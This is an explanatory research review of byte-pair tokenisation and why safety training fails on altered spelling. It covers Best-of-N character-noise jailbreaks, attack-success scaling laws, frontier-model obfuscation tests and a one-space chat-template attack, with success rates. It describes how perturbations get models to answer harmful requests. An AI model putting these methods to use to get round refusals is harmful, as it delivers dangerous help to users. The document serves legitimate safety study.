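# Byte-pair encoding and the failure of safety training on altered spelling

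## How a language model receives text and learns to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers of chat assistants train these models to refuse requests for harmful help. One known failure of this training is that a model that refuses a correctly spelled request will sometimes answer the same request with a few characters wrong, even though a person could still read it easily. One proposed explanation is that the models take in text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are numbered pieces of text that range from a single byte to a whole word, and a small change in spelling can give a word quite different tokens. This explanation depends on how text becomes tokens and what training teaches a model to do with them.

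### Byte-pair encoding

The usual way to cut text into tokens began as a way to save disk space. Gage (1994) called it byte-pair encoding (BPE) in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression*. The algorithm finds the most common pair of adjacent bytes in a file, replaces every copy of that pair with a byte the file does not otherwise use, and repeats. (A byte is a unit of storage that holds one plain English letter.) In Gage's example, the string ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, then XYYD when Y replaces XC. Because a new pair can include bytes from earlier replacements, a few rounds can shrink a long repeated string to a single byte.

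Two decades later, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, used the same loop to build a vocabulary for machine translation. Translation systems of the time typically had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside the list. Each time the new algorithm joins a pair, it adds the joined piece to the vocabulary and records the merge as a rule.

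Their paper includes a short program with a toy corpus in which "low" appears five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The program splits each word into letters plus an end-of-word mark, then counts each pair of adjacent symbols. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No other pair occurs more often, so the first merge joins them. The first five merges are as follows.

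| Merge | Pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end mark | 9 | est, at the end of a word |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

After ten merges "low" and "newest" are single tokens, while "lower" still consists of "low", "e", "r" and the end mark.

To encode new text, the tokeniser (the program that applies the rules) splits it into characters again and applies the merges in their original order. For example, the word "lowest" does not appear in the toy corpus. Rules 1 to 3 build the ending "est", rules 4 and 5 build "low", and no rule joins the two, so the result is [low, est]. This split happens to be sensible, but the procedure does not look for a word's root, or even for the shortest split. The result follows from pair counts in the text the developers used to build the vocabulary, so common words tend to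 end up whole and rare strings in pieces.

A vocabulary that starts from the characters in a corpus has no symbol for any character the corpus lacks. Starting from all of Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, would take more than 130,000 symbols before the first merge. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, started instead from the 256 possible bytes. Computers store all text as bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can spell any string. At worst, a strange string is split into many small pieces. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text.

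Before any merging, a fixed pattern cuts the text into chunks called pretokens (roughly words, numbers, punctuation and runs of space), and no merge may cross the edge of a chunk. Radford and colleagues limited merges because BPE otherwise used separate vocabulary slots for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, describe the pattern for a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o. It keeps a space with the word after it, so " Hello world" becomes " Hello" and " world". A capital after a lowercase letter starts a new chunk, so " camelCase" becomes " camel" and "Case". The pattern groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7.

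BPE then handles each chunk separately, so a word between spaces gets the same tokens whatever surrounds it, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*. Schmidt and colleagues cite a finding that 75 to 90 per cent of chunks become a single token once the vocabulary is complete. A model therefore receives most ordinary words as single tokens.

Schmidt and colleagues report that virtually all current large language models use BPE. The alternatives are used mostly in older model families. *LLBPE* (2026) lists WordPiece, used by the BERT models, and Unigram, used by T5 and ALBERT. WordPiece works from left to right, taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits at each point. A few newer BPE variants allow tokens that span several words, such as "to be".

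### From characters to scores

A teaching notebook from Calvin University runs the phrase "This weekend I plan to" through distilgpt2, a smaller version of GPT-2. The tokeniser splits the phrase into five tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary: 770, 5041, 314, 1410, 284. The network receives only these numbers, and 5041 does not indicate that "weekend" has seven letters or begins with a w.

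The network first looks up each token in its embedding table, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Each row is a list of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding vector. The table makes up nearly half of the model's 82 million adjustable numbers. Training sets these values and places related tokens near one another. When the notebook measures closeness by multiplying vectors together, the nearest neighbours of " weekend" include " Weekend", " weekends" and " week". The vocabulary also holds " to", "to", " To", "To" and " TO" as five separate entries, so the network had to learn any connection between them from text.

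The network adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's place in the sequence. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* includes this step. The sums then pass through a stack of layers, six in distilgpt2. In each layer, self-attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a second step transforms each position separately. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Transformer Explainer* that the early layers tend to capture low-level features and the later ones more abstract meaning.

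After the final layer, the model compares the last position's vector with every row of the embedding table. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i. For "This weekend I plan to", the five highest-scoring tokens are "go", "take", "spend", "make" and "do". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model produces both refusals and harmful answers this way, one token at a time.

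*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) explains that developers usually derive the tokeniser from data in a process separate from the training of the model. Training then adjusts the embeddings and the layers to work with the pieces that the merge rules produce, but it never changes the rules. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) adds that developers typically pick a tokeniser by a few rules of thumb, such as vocabulary size and compression, and rarely revisit the choice, perhaps because trying another one means reworking the entire pipeline.

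### Canonical and non-canonical tokenisation

A BPE vocabulary contains long pieces and the shorter ones they were built from, so more than one sequence of tokens can usually spell the same text. Geh and colleagues give the example of "penguin", which the tokeniser of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, splits into [p, enguin]. But "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary, so [peng, uin] spells the same word.

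A tokenisation of a string is any sequence of vocabulary tokens that forms the string when joined end to end. The canonical tokenisation is the one the tokeniser produces by replaying its merges, and all others are non-canonical. A string of n letters has n − 1 gaps, each of which may or may not be a token boundary, so it has up to 2^(n−1) tokenisations. "Penguin" has 64, minus any that need a piece missing from the vocabulary, and a sentence has astronomically many.

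The tokenisations [p, enguin] and [peng, uin] both appear on a screen as "penguin". Text typed into a chat window always gets the canonical tokenisation. To submit a non-canonical one, a user has to bypass the tokeniser and give the model token numbers directly, which anyone can do with a model on their own computer. A misspelling such as "pengiun", by contrast, is a new text with its own canonical tokenisation. Researchers are interested in non-canonical tokenisations because they change the tokens without changing the text.

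### Pretraining and safety training

A model gets most of its knowledge of language in pretraining. The network receives an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Predicting the next token well can require some grasp of a writer's opinion. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides (2026), a filmgoer reports that the whole value of two hours at the cinema was the popcorn and the drink, and the text ends "The movie was ___".

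Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web documents. Later collections are much larger. Dolma, an open corpus cited in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), holds three trillion tokens. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) notes that text on this scale inevitably includes toxic and dangerous writing. Simply filtering it out can leave a model unable to deal with unsafe requests, so the model learns about harmful subjects first, and developers teach it to refuse afterwards.

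The first method for teaching refusal is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests, pair the harmful ones with refusals and the rest with good answers, and continue the next-token training on these examples. Normally the training error is calculated only on the answer's tokens, so the network learns to produce a refusal after certain request tokens, but SFT does not train it to predict the requests.

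Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a higher predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. If the raters prefer refusals over harmful answers, refusals receive the higher reward.

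Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a reward model. Each training item is a request with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Let A be the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen answer has become since the start of DPO, and B the same quantity for the rejected answer. Training minimises −log σ(β(A − B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. This makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

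*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes how to build such pairs. The model under training writes three answers to each harmful request, plus one refusal that a special instruction makes it write. When the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe reply, the natural refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe reply becomes the rejected one.

Developers commonly use several of these methods in a row. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), keeps that order.

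This training takes far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150 thousand pairs for DPO, most of them on subjects such as chat, coding and science. CoCoNot, one safety dataset in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5 per cent) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5 per cent). For the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), supervised fine-tuning used about 874 million tokens, four fifths of them general instructions. The preference stage used 28,437 pairs, of which 8,275 are labelled "harmful". Safety examples are a small part of the 874 million tokens, which are about one part in 3,400 of Dolma's three trillion. That ratio is only a rough guide to scale, because the two figures come from different projects.

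Safety training makes harmful answers less likely, but it trains on requests in their canonical tokens. Geh and colleagues suspect that the effect may not carry over to other token sequences.

### How researchers measure refusal

The basic test is to send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, provides 510 harmful behaviours to test for and trained classifiers to judge the replies. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack produces a harmful answer.

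That figure means little without the number of attempts per request. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the same model would have an attack success rate of about 5 per cent with one attempt per request and about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20) with twenty.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. Human raters are slow and expensive, and searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy but crude. Many studies now use a second language model as the judge, but Geh and colleagues warn that such judges often fail to catch replies that neither refuse nor properly answer the request. They therefore use StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 and gives high scores only to relevant, accurate answers. The problem is especially awkward for research on altered spelling, because a garbled request may simply confuse the model, and an unreliable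 judge will count the confused reply as a successful attack.

A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything. XSTest, a test set that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, checks for this over-refusal with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts use alarming words innocently, such as asking how to "kill" a Python process. A good model answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones. Training data also affect over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* adds harmless one-sentence requests that begin with words like "Write" or "Explain", because without them its safety data would pair short requests almost only with refusals.

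## What one changed character does to the tokens

Byte-pair encoding treats a misspelled word as a new string. It applies a merge only where that exact pair of pieces occurs, so one wrong letter can block several merges.

### A worked example

Suppose a byte-level tokeniser has learned only five merges, in this order:

1. a + r → ar
2. e + n → en
3. g + ar → gar
4. d + en → den
5. gar + den → garden

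The word "garden" starts as g, a, r, d, e, n. Rules 1 and 2 turn it into g, ar, d, en. Rules 3 and 4 build "gar" and "den", and rule 5 joins them, so the model receives a single token.

If someone replaces the "e" with a 3, as people sometimes do in informal writing, rules 1 and 3 still build "gar". But rule 2 cannot form "en" because there is no "e" before the "n". Without "en", rule 4 cannot form "den", and without "den", rule 5 cannot apply either. The result is [gar, d, 3, n].

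A capital "A" splits the other half of the word. "A" and "a" are different bytes, as different to the tokeniser as "a" and "q", so rule 1 no longer applies, and neither do rules 3 and 5, which depend on it. Rules 2 and 4 still build "den", so the tokens are [g, A, r, den].

| Text | Tokens | Merges that apply | Merges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| garden | [garden] | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| gard3n | [gar, d, 3, n] | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 |
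| gArden | [g, A, r, den] | 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |
| gadren | [g, a, d, r, en] | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| gar den | [gar], [space, den] | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| ga rden | [g, a], [space, r, den] | 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |

Every change in the table blocks rule 5, because the token "garden" needs all six letters in order. The position of the change determines how many smaller merges still happen. Substituting a letter blocks the merges whose results would have contained the original. The "a" is part of "ar", "gar" and "garden", so replacing it blocks three merges. The "g" is part of only "gar" and "garden", so replacing it blocks two, and "6arden" still becomes [6, ar, den].

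By contrast, an inserted space leaves every letter in place but starts a new chunk, so the letters on either side of it can't merge. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) use inserted spaces as an experimental probe for this reason in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*.

Real tokenisers would also cut some of the other altered words before merging begins. Source code on docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, contains the patterns for two OpenAI tokenisers. Both patterns split "gard3n" into "gard", "3" and "n". The newer one also splits "gArden" into "g" and "Arden", while the older one leaves it whole. These cuts would not change the toy results, because none of the surviving merges crosses them.

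A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of merges, so a new letter can also make new merges possible, and the resulting fragments need not be pieces of the original word. *LiteToken*, a 2026 study of BPE vocabularies, gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token but becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types a third "s".

### How far the damage spreads

BPE handles each chunk separately, so changing a character in one word doesn't change the tokens of neighbouring words. In "Water the gard3n daily", the other three words get the same tokens as in the correctly spelled sentence. When Sennrich and colleagues adapted BPE to language, they ignored pairs that cross word boundaries for efficiency. Newer BPE variants with tokens that span several words are an exception, because a typo can break up a token that includes part of the next word.

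Within a chunk, a change at one end can alter tokens further back. GitHub's blog post *So many tokens, so little time* uses an artificial vocabulary in which abacb becomes [ab, ac, b] but abacbb becomes [ab, acbb]. Adding a b at the end replaces the tokens ac and b with the single token acbb, which shortens the sequence. According to *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023), endless chains of such changes are mathematically possible, but long ones seem uncommon and unrealistic.

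The spelling "gard3n" takes four tokens instead of one, so every later token keeps its number but moves three places along and receives a different position vector. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) measured this lengthening in BERT, an older model with a WordPiece tokeniser. At a typo rate of 40 per cent, BERT's inputs grew by almost 30 per cent on two standard language tests. Self-attention also lets later positions draw on the altered ones, so a local change in the token sequence can affect the whole calculation.

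In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared substituting one letter with deleting one word across five families of tokeniser. They counted the token edits needed to turn the original sequence into the altered one. Substituting a letter took 2.7 to 3.7 edits, while deleting a word took only 1.0 to 1.7. But when the two changes disturbed the same number of tokens, deleting a word moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far.

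A changed character disrupts common words most, because they are usually single tokens when spelled correctly. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that typos tended to cause more problems for tokenisers that keep whole words as tokens. Tokenisers with smaller pieces split the correct and misspelled forms more consistently.

### Rare sequences, not unknown tokens

In byte-level BPE, the fragments are always in the model's vocabulary, because every possible byte is a token. Even the "é" in "gardén" only adds two single-byte tokens, since computers normally store that letter as two bytes.

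Other tokenisers do have a marker for unknown text. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a course chapter from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, uses a tiny vocabulary built from "hug", "pug", "pun", "bun" and "hugs". None of these words contains an "m", so a BPE tokeniser that starts from characters turns "mug" into the unknown marker followed by "ug". WordPiece replaces the entire word with the marker, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. Either way, the model cannot distinguish "mug" from "rug", because "r" is missing from the vocabulary too.

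Byte-level BPE loses no information. Joining the tokens [gar, d, 3, n] gives back exactly what the user typed, so the model can work out the word if it learned how during training.

Many of the fragments are also common tokens in other text. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows tiktoken, the name of the company's tokeniser library, split into [t, ik, token]. Similarly, "d", "3" and "n" appear often in other contexts in a model's training data, and training has adjusted their embeddings to suit those contexts. The sequence "gar", "d", "3", "n" rarely appears in that data.

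Some fragments, however, are rare. In the toy vocabulary, rule 3 creates "gar" and rule 5 then absorbs it into "garden". If no other word in ordinary text contained "gar", the model would almost never receive that token. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such tokens intermediate merge residues. Examples from real vocabularies include " includ" and " delet". To find them, the researchers counted how often each token survived to the final split of a large web corpus and how often a later merge absorbed it. They also checked whether it nearly always had the same neighbours. Between 4 and 10 per cent of the English entries in six widely used vocabularies met these criteria.

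Misspellings make the tokeniser use these residues, as with "sembly" above. Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 questions so that each contained a residue, which lowered the score of Alibaba's open model Qwen-3-8B by 1.78 points. When they stopped the tokeniser from using residues, without retraining the model, the loss fell to 0.82 points. Rare fragments make text harder for the model to understand, but the effect was fairly small even on questions altered to contain them.

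### The training-gap argument

This doesn't explain why a model would understand a misspelled request and yet not refuse it. The best-known explanation is mismatched generalisation, proposed by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining is so much larger and more varied than safety training that a model has abilities safety training didn't cover, and a request that relies on one of them may get an answer instead of a refusal.

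Their main example was Base64, an encoding that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64 and gave harmful answers to some of them. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that large models learn Base64 in pretraining and that safety training data contain nothing so unnatural. They could not inspect the data, so they called this explanation only "plausible".

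*Jailbroken* tested mismatched generalisation by using it to design attacks. Other attacks used a second idea, that a model's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to be safe. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the test requests, which included 32 based on the developers' own safety testing and 317 new ones. That makes mismatched generalisation a good guide to where safety training fails, but the results are only weak evidence about tokens. Base64 changes almost everything about a text. The examples in *Jailbroken* include digits in place of letters and words split into parts, but also the replacement of "steal" with "pilfer", a correctly spelled word.

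Li and colleagues turned the general idea into a specific claim about BPE, which they call a training-distribution gap. Their argument has four premises:

1. Altering a safety word (a word that marks a request as harmful) replaces its usual tokens with fragments.
2. The model can still understand the word, because pretraining included plenty of messy text.
3. Safety training included only clean text.
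4. The model's ability to understand and answer carries over to the fragments, but its habit of refusing does not.

If all four hold, the model will answer some requests that it would have refused with correct spelling.

Changing one character must change the tokens, because the tokens join up to give the exact text. The exception is a tokeniser that first tidies the text, for instance by making everything lowercase. Li and colleagues tried about 520,000 single-letter substitutions in harmful requests to four models, and every one changed the tokens.

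Models understand fragmented text quite well, but not perfectly. Zheng and colleagues gave chat models text split in ways that never occurred in training. Across 20 benchmarks, the models kept up to 93.4 per cent of their normal performance with random splits, and up to 90.8 per cent when every character was its own token. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found noticeable drops in performance with ordinary typos, in both large and small models.

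The premise about clean safety data is a factual claim that researchers can check, at least where the data are public.

The last premise is the hardest to defend. Developers also teach models to follow instructions using mostly correctly spelled examples, often in the same stage of training, and that skill survives misspelling, so refusal might be expected to carry over equally well. It may not because there are far fewer safety examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting, which means learning patterns specific to the examples instead of the general rule. Refusal may also depend on recognising a few words quickly and clearly, because a model usually begins its refusal with the first words of its answer. A weaker or later recognition might still be enough for an answer on the right subject. Neither explanation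 follows from the tokenising algorithm. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls mismatched generalisation a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the exact reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

### Before the first layer

According to this argument, the failure starts outside the network, in the token numbers that the tokeniser passes on. For "garden", the network looks up the embedding row for that word. For "gard3n", it looks up four other rows instead. If safety training has tied refusal to the vector of a particular word, an altered spelling prevents that vector from reaching the network's layers.

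*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives some idea of how much this lookup matters. It compared two models that both used GPT-2's tokeniser, so a typo produced the same fragments in each. One had an ordinary embedding table. The other built each token's vector from the token's bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings had similar vectors. Across 110 pairs of correct and misspelled prompts, the spelling-based model kept its top prediction 8.2 percentage points more often. Each model was trained only once, and the experiment measured ordinary prediction, not refusal.

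A model may still refuse if the word's usual vector is missing from the input. The early layers may rebuild the word from its fragments, and the rest of the sentence may make the harmful purpose obvious anyway. Safety training may also have taught a rule general enough to cover the altered spelling.

Every one of Li and colleagues' 520,000 substitutions changed the tokens, but most left the model about as likely to begin with a refusal as before. At the first word of the answer, the team measured the logit gap, which is the highest score among typical refusal words minus the highest score among typical compliance words. A positive gap means that the model leans towards refusing. Depending on the model, only 13 to 25 per cent of the substitutions moved the gap by more than 1. For comparison, the average gap on unaltered requests was between 9 and 16 in the three models for which the paper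 reports it.

### What the argument predicts

Almost any theory of this failure predicts that misspelled requests sometimes get harmful answers. The training-gap argument makes five narrower predictions, each of which could be wrong.

If fragmentation (splitting a word into more and smaller tokens than usual) weakens refusal, then changing the tokens alone should weaken it. But a typo also changes the text, and perhaps the model responds to that, for instance because sloppy spelling resembles jokes or casual chat. Researchers can separate the two with non-canonical tokenisations such as [peng, uin], which change the tokens but not the text. If refusal weakens only when the text changes, fragmentation is not the cause. The separation is not quite complete, because Zheng and colleagues found that models treat unusual token sequences as though they contained misspellings.

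Splitting the words that make a request dangerous should weaken refusal most. If untidy text in general weakened refusal, a typo in "please" would do as much harm as a typo in one of those words. The argument also implies that placing odd characters beside such a word should do less damage than breaking the word itself.

The model should still understand altered requests and give relevant, useful answers, and altered spelling should reduce refusal more than it reduces performance on harmless questions. If both fall together, the apparent successes may just be confused replies. Geh and colleagues found that accuracy on simple questions declines smoothly as a tokenisation moves further from the canonical one. Useful harmful answers should therefore become more common with moderate fragmentation, then less common once the model can no longer follow the request.

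If the argument is right, safety data should contain little or no fragmented text. It would be strong evidence against the argument if a model's safety data included many refusals to misspelled requests and the model still failed on similar spellings.

Finally, if the problem is only a gap in the training data, adding text with altered spelling to safety training should repair refusal selectively. The model should refuse harmful requests with altered spelling and still answer harmless ones altered in the same way. A model that starts to refuse anything with odd spelling has learned a different rule. Even a selective repair would be weaker evidence than it looks, since training on examples of a failure can often fix it whatever the original cause. A failed repair would not settle the question either, because the new examples might be too few or the training method too weak. Li and colleagues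 list a successful selective repair among the results that would refute their account. That fits a stronger claim, that the fault lies in the tokeniser and ordinary retraining cannot fix it.

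## Black-box tests with altered prompts

The simplest way to test the effect of altered spelling is to send altered requests to a model and read its answers. Researchers call this a black-box test because they look only at the model's input and output. They don't need access to its internal numbers, so they can also test commercial models this way.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known test of this kind is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The team took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and randomly altered the characters of each one, keeping the text readable. They sent the altered request to the model, had GPT-4o grade the answer, and repeated the process with new random changes until they got a harmful answer or reached 10,000 attempts. They did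 not use earlier failures to choose the changes. They also checked every flagged answer by hand and counted it if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for three models of that time. The range for Gemini at 100 attempts follows from the share of its successes that came within the first 100 attempts.

| Model | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
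|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 56 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 to 15 | 24 | 50 |

When the team sent each request once with its normal spelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 per cent of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. (They had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter.)

Some of the increase is luck. Chat software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token, which removes nearly all the randomness from the answers. To measure the effect of luck, Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 500 times each at temperature 1. Altered requests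 succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often, depending on the model, so the alterations clearly do much more than provide extra attempts. When they repeated the full attack at temperature 0, the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

However, altered prompts that had worked once usually failed when the team sent them again. At temperature 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave another harmful answer 15 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 46 per cent of the time.

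If the training-gap argument is right, alterations should work best when they break up the words that make a request dangerous. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns by giving models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts and asking them to describe each list. The descriptions did not differ significantly, and the team found no clear relation between the alterations and the content of the request. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because nobody counted which words each attempt had split, and random changes across a whole request probably damage the dangerous words in most failed attempts too. Tests that alter only chosen words can address the prediction more directly.

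The content of the request affected how many attempts an attack needed. Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

In a July 2026 rerun reported in *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested character noise on three undefended open models. Within 100 attempts, it succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful behaviours for Llama-3.1-8B, 92 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 62 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Only 11, 17 and 4 per cent of single attempts succeeded, respectively.

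### How success grows with more attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results well: −log S = aN^(−b), where S is the success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of a large attack from a smaller one. From the first 1,000 attempts on text, the formula predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

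*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation for the pattern. If each attempt on a particular request has the same chance θ of success, the chance that the model resists N attempts is (1 − θ)^N, which shrinks exponentially. But θ differs between requests. The easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the share of requests that the model still resists shrinks more slowly than an exponential. If θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, that share is roughly proportional to N^(−α) for large N. The exponent α is small when many requests have a θ close to zero. This agrees with the earlier formula when S, the share of requests that have succeeded, is close to 1, because −log S is then almost equal to 1 − S.

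The same study also tested GPT-4.1-mini, a somewhat newer model from OpenAI. After 1,000 attempts, altered text had succeeded on 93 or 89 per cent of requests, depending on which automated judge graded the answers.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and argues that the logarithm of θ approximately follows a bell curve. That leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising with more attempts. In Biroli's data it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. For two Qwen models, Biroli fitted both distributions to results from up to 100 alterations per request and extrapolated to 10,000. Biroli's estimates of the share of requests still resisted were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for the Beta distribution.

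Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all of them, the curve depends on the single hardest request, and the chance of resisting any one request always shrinks exponentially.

The earlier studies partly support a rising exponent. Such an exponent would make forecasts from small attacks too low, and Hughes and colleagues consistently underestimated the final rate on the models with the highest rates. Feng and colleagues likewise predicted 89 and 83 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, where the measured rates were 93 and 89. But Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the dispute is not settled for larger models.

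The absolute rates in such studies also depend heavily on the automated judge. In a blind human audit of 500 answers, Biroli found that only 14 per cent of the answers one judge had flagged were harmful, against 79 per cent for another. The new law held under both judges.

Neither account includes much about tokens. Most of Biroli's experiments kept the requests' normal spelling and added noise directly to the embedding vectors. An appendix reports the same structure for character noise. If noise that changes no tokens produces the same kind of curve, the curve cannot show that fragmentation is the cause.

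### Recent frontier models

The 2024 rates do not apply to the strongest models of 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. One set of tests applied six fixed transformations to each request, for 46,956 attempts per model. Three transformations encode, encipher or split the text, and the others add role-play, an encyclopaedia framing or worked examples. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Opus 4.8 gave 80 such answers (0.17 per cent of attempts) and Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04 per cent).

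The six transformations together worked on at most about 1 per cent of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent of those to Fable 5, assuming every success came from a different request. Attacks in which another model reworded the request after each refusal worked on 8.5 per cent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent of those to Fable 5. Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models, and that the remaining weakness lies in how a request is framed.

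That conclusion is well supported for fixed transformations tried once each, but it may not hold for thousands of random alterations. If every attempt on every request had an independent 0.17 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed on about 16 per cent of requests. The real figure would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier requests. The measured rates are lower bounds, because the five judges saw only answers that a first automated scorer had flagged.

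These results may not carry over to other models. Franco did not run the fixed transformations on the newer Fable 5.1, which was much more vulnerable than Fable 5 to simple persuasion (7.6 per cent compared with 0.4). The study included no models from other companies.

### One appended space

Refusal can also fail when every word in the request stays whole. Lin, Brown and colleagues discovered this through an error in another experiment and reported it in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2025). Chat software puts each user's message inside a chat template, a fixed text that usually ends with a label marking the start of the model's answer. The team added one space after that label, where users of an ordinary chat window cannot type, and sent 100 harmful requests to each of 14 open models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for seven of them.

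| Model | Normal template | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Llama-7B | 1 | 92 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |

The scoring was crude because it counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. The researchers checked 80 answers by hand and agreed with the score on 74.

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining. Tokenisers normally join a space to the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token that appears in unusual contexts. In a sample of 10,000 web documents, the token after a lone space was a number at least 96 per cent of the time for five of the six tokenisers they compared, and 53 per cent of the time for the sixth. They suggest that a lone space therefore leads a model to start a numbered list. Once the answer has begun that way, the model tends to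 continue the list rather than refuse.

The models' first tokens partly support this explanation. With the normal template, no model began its answer with a number. With the space added, Guanaco-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B did so for 82 to 98 per cent of requests. But ChatGLM-6B and Llama-7B never did, and their harmful answers still rose sharply, so lists can't fully explain the increase.

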